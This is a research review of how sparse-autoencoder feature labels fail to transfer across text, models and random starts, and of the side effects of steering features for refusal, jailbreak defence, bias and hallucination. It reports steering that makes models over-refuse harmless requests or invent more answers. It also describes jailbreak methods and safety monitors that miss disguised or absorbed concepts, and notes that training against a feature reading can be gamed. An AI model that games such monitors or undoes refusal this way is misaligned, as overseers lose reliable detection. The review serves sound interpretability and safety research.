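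Features labelled as responding to a meaning missed that meaning up to four times more often in Serbian than in reworded English, and more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script. The gap grew in deeper layers. The labels gave no indication of this, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* suggests that they describe how a feature behaves in the languages and alphabets most common in the model's training data. A monitor that uses a feature labelled "threats of violence" could therefore work well in English tests but miss threats in Serbian.

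Labels can also leave out the kind of text that distinguishes one feature from another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that an expert had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels between them, and 101 features were labelled "plural nouns". The expert noted that one of these is active in algebra and others in scientific writing. The label may be true of all 101, but an operator who picks one at random and uses it on legal contracts may find that it is never active.

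### The text and the random start behind an SAE

A label can't help if the SAE never learned the relevant feature. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, 2024) looked for a feature that controls refusal in a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Refusal is a useful test case because Arditi and colleagues had already found a single direction that controls it. Removing this direction from a chat model's activations makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. A good SAE should be able to express the direction with a few features.

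Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of the same model. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens, one on text from the Pile, a large collection made up mostly of web pages, books and articles, and the other on conversations with chatbots. On chat text, the first SAE reconstructed 75% of the variance and the second 81%, a modest difference.

A single feature from the chat SAE matched the refusal direction about as well as 32 features from the Pile SAE. The two most important features in the chat SAE were active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refuses. In the Pile SAE, one of the most important features was active on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

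The researchers then took the feature in each SAE that was closest to the refusal direction and removed its direction from the model on 100 harmful requests. Removing the chat feature's direction suppressed refusals better than removing the Pile feature's, and slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. The Pile feature seemed to represent references to harm in general, since it was often active on words such as "bomb". This is probably because the Pile contains plenty of text about harm but few harmful instructions to an assistant, and an SAE with a limited number of features uses them to represent what is common in its training data.

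An operator who searched a catalogue made from such text for "refusal" might find the feature for harm instead and conclude that steering doesn't work. Even with an accurate label and competent steering, the operator would fail because the catalogue lacks a better feature. Rewriting labels can't fix this, but training the SAE further on the kind of text it will be used on can, as McDougall and colleagues attempted for Gemma Scope 2.

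The evidence comes from one very small model and one SAE per corpus. Having only one SAE per corpus matters because two SAEs can differ a great deal even when trained on the same text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs for Pythia 160M, a small research model, on the same text in the same order, changing only the random numbers from which training starts. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the detectors and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

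By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Many of the unmatched features were not noise. One feature's label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.87 on detection, even though the feature's nearest match in the other SAE was almost unrelated. Still, labels for shared features scored better on average. The overlap shrank with SAE size and grew with longer training. It was also greater between SAEs that use ReLU than between those that keep a fixed number of features active.

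A published catalogue is one of many that the same procedure could have produced from different random starts, so a concept's absence from it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the first Gemma Scope used the same random start, so comparing those SAEs with one another can't reveal this variation.

The missing features may often be minor ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features which reappear across training runs account for most of an SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The others have little individual effect and mostly respond to rare words or spellings. As a group, they occupy much the same part of the activation space in each run, so the SAEs seem to be dividing the same information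 differently. This is more reassuring for an operator interested in common topics than for one who wants to monitor a rare and dangerous behaviour, because rarer features are more likely to vary between runs.

The random start alone probably doesn't explain the results on refusal. Kissane and colleagues trained another pair of SAEs on the base version of the model, one on chat text and one on the Pile. The chat-text SAE for the base model rebuilt the refusal direction better than the Pile SAE for the chat model did, so in this case the right training text mattered more than the right version of the model.

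### From a base model to its chat-tuned version

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, separated the effects of changing the text and changing the model on a larger scale. They trained SAEs on web text for the base versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat text with the base model raised the share of variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct by about 5%. Switching to the chat-tuned model as well added another 2% to 3%. Reconstruction hardly worsened for the Qwen models, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training text.

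These losses are small enough that using a base-model SAE on a chat model looks reasonable, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the same features are active on the same tokens. The researchers gave identical text to each base model and its chat version, then selected the 13% to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most. On those tokens, the active features overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.5, on the measure used in the Serbian study. Some disagreement is inevitable on tokens selected this way, but the SAEs still reconstructed the chat model's activations well, using other features. The researchers call this *feature drift*. Fine-tuning seems to reuse the base model's features and change when they are active.

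Refusal again shows the practical consequences. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues used one base-model SAE to find the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests, first in the base model and then in the chat model. Only 5 features appeared in both lists. They combined the directions of each list to approximate the refusal direction and steered the chat model with the result:

| Features chosen from | Safe answers to harmful requests after removing the direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
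|---|---|---|
| the base model's activity | about 70% | under 5% |
| the chat model's activity | about 10% | about 50% |

Without steering, nearly all answers to harmful requests were safe. The SAE contained useful directions for controlling refusal in the chat model, but most features chosen by their activity in the base model would have been the wrong ones.

Automated labels for a base-model SAE usually come from the base model's activity, so they could mislead in the same way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen avoided this problem by writing their labels from the chat model's answers. This takes little work compared with training a new SAE, since it only requires running chat text through the chat model and relabelling the same features.

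### Choosing a feature on one set of questions and using it on another

Even with the right SAE and the right model, an operator who picks a feature from examples may pick one that works only on those examples. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using features that detect whether a question has an answer. A monitor for made-up answers would need a feature like this. Answerability is also abstract, so it can look very different from one kind of question to another.

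They used a chat-tuned Gemma 2 model and Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 features. From 2,000 reading-comprehension questions, half of them unanswerable, they selected the features that best separated the two halves and fitted a simple classifier to each. They also trained ordinary probes on the same questions. Then they tried both on other kinds of question:

- short passages that do or don't contain the answer, such as a report of an arrest followed by a question about where it happened
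- yes-or-no questions about a passage
- equations in which a needed value may be missing
- questions about the age of a person who is either a famous actor or an invented name

On new reading-comprehension questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. Elsewhere, results at the later of the two layers varied widely. Several features and the probe did well on the equations. A few features matched the probe on the short passages, and some did fairly well on the celebrities, where the probe did badly. The features failed on the yes-or-no questions. Most results were worse at the earlier layer. Rewording the instructions in five ways made almost no difference, so the features were sensitive to the kind of question rather than the wording of the prompt.

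The SAE did contain good features for the other tasks. When the researchers searched each dataset separately, they always found a feature with over 80% accuracy. Luck in searching so many candidates can't explain this, since the best of 131,000 useless features would reach only about 60% on the smallest dataset. But the best features for the other datasets were often not the ones found using the reading-comprehension questions. Using up to five features together improved accuracy on the original questions but didn't improve the best results on new ones.

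Heindrich and colleagues conclude that the usual search can miss a feature that generalises well even when the SAE has one. Alternatively, there may be no single feature for answerability, and the model may use separate features for missing facts, missing variables and unknown people. In either case, an operator can't tell from one dataset which feature to trust on another, and should search several kinds of text at once. Ordinary probes aren't a safe alternative, because their accuracy on new kinds of question changed considerably when the researchers drew a different sample of training questions.

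These features were selected using examples, so the experiment shows how well such a selection transfers to different text, but not whether a feature labelled "unanswerable questions" would have done better.

### A jailbreak defence on attacks it had not seen

For steering, the most thorough test of transfer comes from a defence against jailbreaks. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, call their method CC-Delta. It compares a harmful request on its own with the same request inside a jailbreak prompt. For each pair of prompts and each feature, it computes

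d = (average activity on the words of the plain request) − (average activity on the same words inside the jailbreak).

The method uses a statistical test to discard features without a consistent difference, then ranks the rest by |median of d| / (standard deviation of d), where d is a feature's difference within a pair. A feature that shifts by a similar amount in every pair therefore ranks above one with large but erratic shifts. To steer, the method adds a multiple of the average difference to the top features, which pushes the model's activations back towards those for the plain request, which the model would normally refuse.

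This amounts to adding one fixed vector to every activation, as in ordinary steering. While the vector is being built, the SAE filters out whatever did not shift consistently.

Assogba and colleagues chose the features using 2,020 pairs from five attacks that leave the original request intact. They then tested the defence on new requests with those attacks, with one structurally different attack of the same family, and with six that reword the request. They also tested it on an adaptive attack, in which another model keeps revising the prompt in response to the defended model's answers. They compared the defence with a steering vector computed as a difference in means from the same pairs and applied at the same layer.

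The table gives safety scores, where 100 means no answer was harmful. Each method could use the highest strength that did not lower fluency, knowledge or instruction-following by more than ten points.

| Model | Twelve attacks: no defence | Ordinary vector | CC-Delta | Adaptive attack: no defence | Ordinary vector | CC-Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 22.0 | 24.4 | 29.6 |
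| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 19.4 | 21.8 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 17.3 | 18.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 17.3 | 21.1 | 36.4 |

Five of the twelve attacks were also used to choose the features. The researchers report that on the other seven, CC-Delta balanced safety and usefulness better than the ordinary vector on all four models. On Gemma 2 9B, the ordinary vector did better on the original five attacks and CC-Delta did better on the other seven, as one would expect if the SAE filtered out details specific to the training attacks.

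CC-Delta scored highest on every model under the adaptive attack, but with a ten-point limit most of the protection was still missing. With a 25-point limit, its scores rose to between 34 and 68, compared with 18 to 48 for the ordinary vector.

Part of CC-Delta's lead may come from having two settings to tune, the number of features and the steering strength, while the ordinary vector has only strength. More combinations give more chances of finding one that scores well within the limit. A simpler defence, putting a reminder to behave responsibly in front of the prompt, was also competitive on the twelve attacks. It raised Llama's safety score to 77.3, higher than CC-Delta did, with no loss of usefulness, but it scored three to seven points lower than CC-Delta on the other three models.

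The results are good evidence that SAE features selected by contrast can transfer to unfamiliar prompts. They don't support selecting features by label, which Assogba and colleagues avoided because they consider automated labels too unreliable. Of the top 25 features for Llama, the first has a label about freedom of speech and assembly. Others are labelled as responding to healthy drinks, circular shapes and Java code, and four have no label. Searching the labels for "jailbreak" or "harmful request" would have found almost none of the 25.

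The labels may not be the only problem. On plain requests, 20 of the 25 features have nearly the same average activity, between 10.7 and 11.0, and 19 of the 25 are never active in the jailbreak versions. Features for such different subjects are unlikely to match this closely by chance. They may all be responding to something the plain requests share, such as their position at the start of the prompt. Top-activating passages from ordinary text would not reveal this.

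### Choosing by label and steering on new text

A direct test of labelled control would involve choosing each feature by its published label alone, then steering with it on text that was not used to train the SAE or to label its features. No published test of this kind has been found as of October 2026.

AxBench comes closest to testing whether labels hold on a different kind of text. Wu and colleagues chose features by label and steered with them on general chat requests, which differ from the passages the labels were based on. But they did not also steer on text similar to those passages, so we can't tell how much the change of text contributed to the low scores.

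Other benchmarks contain parts of a better design. *SAEScientist-Bench*, which tests AI agents on finding features, has a judge compare three answers to each of 20 prompts without knowing which is which: one unsteered, one steered with the feature, and one steered with a random direction of the same size. The judge rates how strongly the concept appears and how well each answer does its task, and flags incoherent text. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures whether each feature's effect keeps the same direction across contexts, for 300 features in each of four models, and uses newly selected features and contexts for a final check.

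A decisive experiment could combine these as follows:

1. Draw 200 labels at random from a catalogue and fix the feature for each before any steering. Where several features share a label, choose one at random, as a user might.
2. Collect prompts of four kinds: passages from the corpus behind the labels, text from another source, chat requests, and translations into a language that is rare in the SAE's training text. Everything except the first kind should date from after the release of the SAE and its labels.
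3. Choose the steering strength for each feature on the first kind of prompt and keep it for the others.
4. On the same prompts, test a random direction of equal size, a steering vector computed only from examples of the first kind, and a plain instruction.
5. Have judges rate the answers without knowing how they arose.
6. Record how active each feature is on unsteered text that contains its concept, so that a failure to detect the concept can be told apart from a failure to produce it.

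With 200 features, the margin of error on a success rate near 50% is about seven percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large drop from one kind of text to another. Repeating the test on the chat model, once with Gemma Scope 2's SAEs for the base model and once with those for the chat model, would show how much a mismatch between SAE and model lowers the success rate. Checking the effect of the random initialization would require training more SAEs, which is feasible for the smaller models.

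Comparing labelled features with the steering vectors is important because it could help explain any loss of effect on new text. If the features worked on familiar text but lost much more of their effect on new text than the vectors did, the catalogues would have a transfer problem that better training text and broader labelling might reduce. If both lost about the same, the cause would more likely lie in the model or in steering itself. If the features already failed on the passages their labels were based on, as the AxBench scores suggest many would, distribution shift would be a secondary problem for steering.

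## What else changes when a feature is steered

Steering a feature can have the effect its label describes and other effects as well. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), researchers strengthened a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet with a label about anti-abortion views. The model chose anti-abortion answers much more often, as expected from the label, but it also chose more anti-immigration answers. Testing the label only on questions about abortion would have missed the effect on immigration answers.

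Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, call the absence of such effects *specificity* and distinguish three kinds. Suppose an operator wants a chatbot to stop refusing harmless requests:

- **General specificity:** the chatbot still writes fluently and does arithmetic as well as before.
- **Control specificity:** it still refuses harmful requests, the behaviour most closely related to the one the operator is changing.
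- **Robust specificity:** it still refuses harmful requests when a jailbreak disguises them.

### Twenty-nine features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's researchers took 29 features from the largest of their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias or politics. The full list, in Durmus (2024), *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*, includes features labelled as being about ageism, racism, left-wing politics, impartiality, refusal and Asian food. The researchers steered with each one at strengths from −20 to 20 and ran four evaluations:

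- BBQ, a multiple-choice test of nine kinds of stereotype, such as those about age, disability and religion
- multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, written by a language model
- MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects
- PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge

Steering any of the 29 features between −5 and 5 did little damage to MMLU or PubMedQA scores. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply. The researchers call this range the "sweet spot" and were surprised that all the features shared it. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model offered versions with "he" and with "she". With a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" set to 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment on the history of the profession. At 12, outside the sweet spot, it ignored the sentence and discussed the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

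The study refers to "Scaling Monosemanticity" for details of the steering method. If the study's steering strengths are also multiples of a feature's highest activity, the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, which used a strength of 10, was well outside the sweet spot.

Off-target effects also appeared inside it. These are changes in percentage points as the strength rose from −5 to 5:

| Feature | Effect on the subject of its label | Effect on another subject |
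|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion | anti-abortion answers +50 | anti-immigration answers +21.6 |
| Immigrants taking jobs from native workers | anti-immigration answers +3.9 | not reported |
| Gender bias awareness | gender bias +10 | age bias +13 |

Steering the abortion feature changed answers about immigration over five times as much as steering the immigration feature did. According to Anthropic, the abortion feature does not appear to be active on text about immigration, so an operator would not have expected this effect from its top-activating examples.

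Turning up the "gender bias awareness" feature made the model more biased, although an operator might well turn it up to reduce bias. The researchers suggest that the model overemphasised gender in its answers. They also point out that a label about bias doesn't indicate whether steering will increase or decrease it.

Some off-target effects may reflect real connections between subjects. Views on abortion and immigration tend to go together in American politics, and a feature for one may partly represent a political identity. Prompts had a similar side effect, with anti-immigration answers rising from 16% to 51% when the researchers told the model to be generally against abortion instead of generally in favour of abortion rights. So the feature's side effect may come from what the model has learned about people rather than from a fault in the SAE, though an operator would still need to know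 about it.

Turning up either "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to reduce all nine kinds of bias on BBQ. With the "multiple perspectives" feature at 5, age bias fell by 17% and disability bias by 7%, though the overall bias score fell by only about 3%. The neutrality feature slightly reduced the model's accuracy on BBQ, while the other left it unchanged. These results are the study's best evidence that feature steering could be useful, and here the labels would have led an operator to the right features.

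These results come from multiple-choice tests with ten sampled answers per question, and Anthropic describes the measurements as noisy. The 29 features and 11 kinds of bias make 319 combinations, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Anthropic also steered the model while it read the question, which may have changed how it understood the question as well as how it answered.

### Turning up refusal in Phi-3 Mini

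O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make a model safer by steering it to refuse more. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training, and an SAE with about 25,000 features on the model's sixth layer. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail, recorded the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal, and clamped each of them at 12 on a sample of 250 other prompts. They mainly studied the feature that produced the most refusals of harmful requests, which they chose without using labels.

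| | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Successful jailbreaks over several turns (Crescendo) | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
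| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering the feature improved safety well beyond the Molotov cocktail prompt. But at a strength of 10, WildGuard refusals rose by 32 points for harmful requests and 35 points for harmless ones. The feature seems to have made the model refuse more often, largely regardless of whether a request was harmful.

The steered model scored lower on the other tests because it got more questions wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers, so over-refusal doesn't explain the losses. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the model became much more likely to choose option C. The SAE's reconstruction doesn't explain the losses either, since passing activations through the SAE without steering lowered the MMLU score by only about two points and slightly improved the mathematics score.

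The researchers checked whether the damage was specific to refusal by turning up a feature that makes the model discuss Western philosophy. This could reduce accuracy even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In the sample of 250 prompts, turning up the philosophy feature also made the model refuse 34% of harmful requests, down from about 58% without steering, and 30% of harmless ones, up from about 6%. "Philosophy" would be a fair label for this feature, but it doesn't indicate that steering the feature affects safety.

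O'Brien and colleagues don't know why steering does so much damage. Two features are too few to show whether the cause is something about SAE features or just the size of the change. Steering with random directions of equal length could help to settle this.

Weaker steering did much less harm. One automated attack appends a string optimised to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". Clamping the main feature and a second refusal feature both at 4 reduced this attack's success rate from 54% to 13%. It lowered the MMLU score by three points and did not lower the mathematics score. In another attack, a second model keeps rewriting the request. Clamping the main feature at 6 reduced that attack's success rate only from 91% to 82%, and it had to be clamped at 12 to reduce the rate to 10%. The side effects an operator has to accept therefore depend on the attack.

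They can also set in suddenly. On Llama 3.1 8B, O'Brien and colleagues clamped a refusal feature at increasing strengths:

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |

At a steering strength of 1.5, the trade-off looks acceptable for some uses. Between 2.5 and 3, refusals of harmful requests rose by two points while performance on mathematics collapsed. MMLU scores fell by only six points over the same range, so an operator who tested capability only with multiple-choice questions, as in the study of Claude 3 Sonnet, could have missed the collapse.

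### Later attempts to limit the damage

One remedy is *conditional steering*, which changes activations only when a signal indicates that steering is needed. O'Brien and colleagues used a classifier to detect unsafe prompts and steered the model only on those. This avoided much of the damage and kept 28 of the 38 points that constant steering had added to refusals on WildGuard. But the method depends on the classifier, which attackers may also fool. An operator with a good classifier could also simply block the prompts it flags. The researchers suggest steering on prompts where the classifier is uncertain.

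Researchers have also steered many features at once. *REINS* (2026) edits features at every layer, on the grounds that the refusal signal is spread across layers and a single feature captures too little of it. As a control, which many earlier demonstrations lacked, it also sets the same number of randomly chosen features to zero. The jailbreak defence by Assogba and colleagues also combines many features, but it failed to stop most adaptive attacks when the loss of usefulness was kept small.

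The side effects may occur partly because refusal is a mixture of several features. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) decomposes the refusal direction of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and finds features for apologies, polite phrasing, official language, hedging and the first person. Turning up any of these could change the model's tone in answers unrelated to refusal. So far, the evidence mostly shows when these features are active, since the study tested only one of them by intervention. The SAE also reconstructed only half of the variance.

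Progress is hard to judge when studies define success differently. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents SAEs for Qwen3, counts steering as successful if the model refuses both harmful and harmless requests, and counts phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals. This is a reasonable test of whether features control refusal, but by the same standard the over-refusal in Phi-3 Mini would be a success.

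### A feature for unknown names

Models often invent facts about unfamiliar people and places. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 2B that indicate whether the model recognises a name, and their interventions suggested that these features affect whether it answers. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, links them to a mechanism that Anthropic described in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which features for familiar names suppress a default refusal. Such a feature looks well suited to steering, because an operator could use it to make a model decline questions about unfamiliar names and answer the others.

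*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino, 2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. The best feature separated known from unknown names with an AUC of 0.81. Two ordinary probes reached 0.86 and 0.89, but the differences are small enough to be chance. The feature therefore worked as a detector, but steering with it did not affect whether the model refused the right questions.

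Vicentino then ablated the top 200 features together, about 0.3% of the SAE. This time the effect was 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of the same size. By the usual standard, the experiment had found a control for hallucination. But when a Claude model checked whether the answers were true, this is what had happened to questions about known names:

| | Before | After |
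|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8% | 0% |
| Incorrect answers | 62% | 77% |

The share of remaining answers, presumably mostly refusals, fell from 30% to 23%. The model was making up more answers, but someone who counted only refusals would see fewer of them on names the model knows and take that for an improvement. The comparison with random features showed that these 200 features had a particular effect, but identifying it required reading the answers.

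The starting accuracy of 8% is odd because it suggests that the model hardly knew the names involved. The questions may have been very hard or the judge very strict. Either would make the experiment a poor test of whether steering can improve a model that already does fairly well, but wouldn't show that the apparent success was real.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) reports a similar gap between detection and control for features that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When the researchers raised these features in three steps, the effect on the answer grew with every step in only 51.8% of feature-question pairs, compared with 46.6% for random active features.

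### Side effects of steering vectors

The broadest studies of side effects use steering vectors computed from examples, not features from a catalogue. Goyal and Daumé left out SAEs because earlier studies had found them worse at steering and prone to missing concepts such as refusal. Their results may still apply to features, because steering with a vector and steering with a feature both add a direction to the model's activations.

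They set out to reduce over-refusal in four chat models with up to 8 billion parameters, using five methods. To keep the models safe, they included examples of refusing harmful requests when computing the vectors. These are the results for the simplest method, difference in means, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
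|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Scores on MMLU and mathematics also usually stayed close to their original levels. An operator who tested general abilities and ordinary harmful requests would therefore have approved most of these vectors, yet all four models became easier to jailbreak. The other methods had the same weakness to varying degrees.

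Goyal and Daumé explain this by comparing activations. A jailbreak makes the activation of a harmful request more like those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also makes it more likely to answer the jailbroken one. If that is right, a feature that separates harmful from harmless requests in ordinary text could fail in the same way, however accurate its label is.

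Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked for side effects across a wider range of behaviour. They applied five kinds of steering to three models and measured harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, *entanglement*, is

√( (1/n) Σ (score after steering − score before)² ),

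where the sum runs over the n datasets that the steering was not meant to affect. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling out. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, the average change is only −1, but the entanglement is √((36 + 64)/2), or about 7.

Social behaviour and moral or political judgement changed most. Models steered to comply with harmful requests also became more sycophantic and did more to prolong conversations. Some effects reversed between models. Steering models away from contradicting the text they were given moved Gemma 2 2B to the left politically and Llama 3.1 8B to the right. The side effects found in one model may therefore be a poor guide to those in another.

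Reasoning was much more stable, with an entanglement below 2%, in contrast to the losses in Phi-3 Mini. But Siu and colleagues had discarded directions that strongly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions, and without that check overall entanglement often more than doubled. The result therefore doesn't prove that steering with vectors has fewer side effects than steering with features. Conditional steering usually offered a better balance between the intended effect and side effects, but it still made Llama more biased and partly undid its refusal training when used against hallucination.

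A single score can miss a side effect of steering. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* compares bias steering in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, and the overall bias score did not show this. Operators usually deploy fine-tuned models, so a lower bias score after steering with a vector or a feature does not by itself show that the model uses fewer stereotypes.

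### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every feature on dozens of behaviours would take a lot of compute. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (June 2026), Evan Duan examined whether quickly computed statistics could identify in advance which SAE features cause side effects when steered.

Duan steered with each feature on short Wikipedia passages and measured stability and collateral. *Stability* is how closely the effects on the next token point in the same direction across passages. *Collateral* is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

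The predictors describe the feature as it is before steering. They include how often it is active, which other features are active with it, how strongly its direction affects token scores directly, and how close its direction is to those of its neighbours. The reason for including the neighbours is that, for a small steering strength c, the change in a later feature j is approximately

c · (∇φ_j · d_f),

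where φ_j is the activity of feature j as a function of the activation and d_f is the steered direction. If the direction lies in a crowded region, it is likely to overlap with what many later features respond to.

The predictions of a simple regression on these statistics had the following rank correlations with the measured values. The last column compares the features predicted to be cleanest and messiest, on passages left out of the regression.

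| Model | Stability | Collateral | Difference on new passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | cleaner features more stable, with 13% less collateral |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | cleaner features more stable |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 4% less collateral |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 26% less collateral |

For roughly bell-shaped data, rank correlations of 0.4 and 0.6 mean putting two features in the right order about 64% and 71% of the time, well above chance. In every model, the regression beat predictions based only on how often or how strongly a feature is active. Crowding was the best guide in GPT-2, but in Llama the best guide to collateral was the direct effect on token scores. The general procedure therefore transferred between models, but a formula fitted to one may not work on another. Replacing Llama's SAE with one four times as large also changed which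 features the screening helped to select.

A catalogue could print such a prediction beside each label with little extra work, once a few hundred features had been steered to fit the regression for that SAE. The prediction would help users choose between features with similar labels. It would be a weak safety warning, for three reasons. The ranking is only relative, and even the features ranked cleanest in Llama had a stability of just 0.22, where 1 would mean the same direction every time. Duan also steered only at the last token of each passage and mostly at a single low strength. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral had already faded when the strength was doubled.

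Most importantly, collateral counts changes in other features, not in behaviour. From a high value, Anthropic's researchers might have predicted that steering the anti-abortion feature would disturb many other features, but not that it would change answers about immigration. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) comes closer to what an operator needs, although it also concerns steering vectors. It presents a matrix for models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with a row for each steered behaviour and columns showing how 67 behaviours changed. A similar row for each feature could show which side effects to expect. Someone would have to measure at least some of these rows by steering, and repeat the work for each model, because Gemma and Llama responded so differently in the tests by Siu and colleagues.

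## Whether labelled features can guard a model's alignment

Someone who turns up a feature for formal English can see from the answers whether it worked. A developer worried about a model's alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend) is often looking for behaviour that is rare or hidden, and may have nothing to compare a feature's reading with. How much a wrong label matters then depends on what the developer does with the feature:

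| Use | What the developer does | What has to be true | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in deployment | acts on alarms from a feature | the feature is active in nearly every case of the concept and in almost nothing else | rates of misses and false alarms on realistic traffic, including disguised cases |
| Audit before release | reads or suppresses features to explain what a model does | the label often points to something worth checking | independent confirmation of each finding |
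| Signal in training | rewards the model for keeping a feature low | the label stays true while training changes the model | tests of both the detector and the behaviour, during and after training |

Wrong labels do the least harm in an audit, where someone checks each lead before acting on it, and the most harm in training, where a model rewarded for a low reading on a feature can earn the reward in any way that lowers the reading.

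### How a feature misses part of its own concept

A monitor for deception should raise an alarm at every kind of deception. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that the way SAEs are trained makes this harder. They studied the first letter of a word, a concept for which they could check every answer. One Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a feature that is active on most words starting with S (F1 score 0.81), but not on "short", where a feature for that specific word is active instead.

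The model still has the information about the first letter. The direction of the "short" feature contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main feature's does, but the "short" feature is about five times as active on this word, so it adds a similar amount. When the researchers ablated the "short" feature, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell far more than when they ablated any other feature. After they removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction, ablating the feature had no significant effect. They call this *feature absorption*, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

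The penalty on active features in the SAE's loss causes absorption. An SAE that represents "short" with both a "short" feature and a general "starts with S" feature is penalized for two active features. Because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can instead build the S direction into the "short" feature and leave the general feature off, which reconstructs the activation equally well with one active feature. In a toy model with four known concepts, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with another, the detector for the general concept did not activate whenever the specific one was present. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss in this setup, so training for longer with the same loss is unlikely to remove it.

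Something similar could happen to a safety concept. Invoice fraud is a kind of deception, so if an SAE has a feature for invoice fraud, its "deception" feature might not activate on invoice fraud. The label "deception" would still fit all the top-activating examples. A detection score could miss the gap too, since few of the inactive passages in the test would be about invoice fraud. Ablating the "deception" feature would change nothing in cases of invoice fraud, because the feature would already be at zero.

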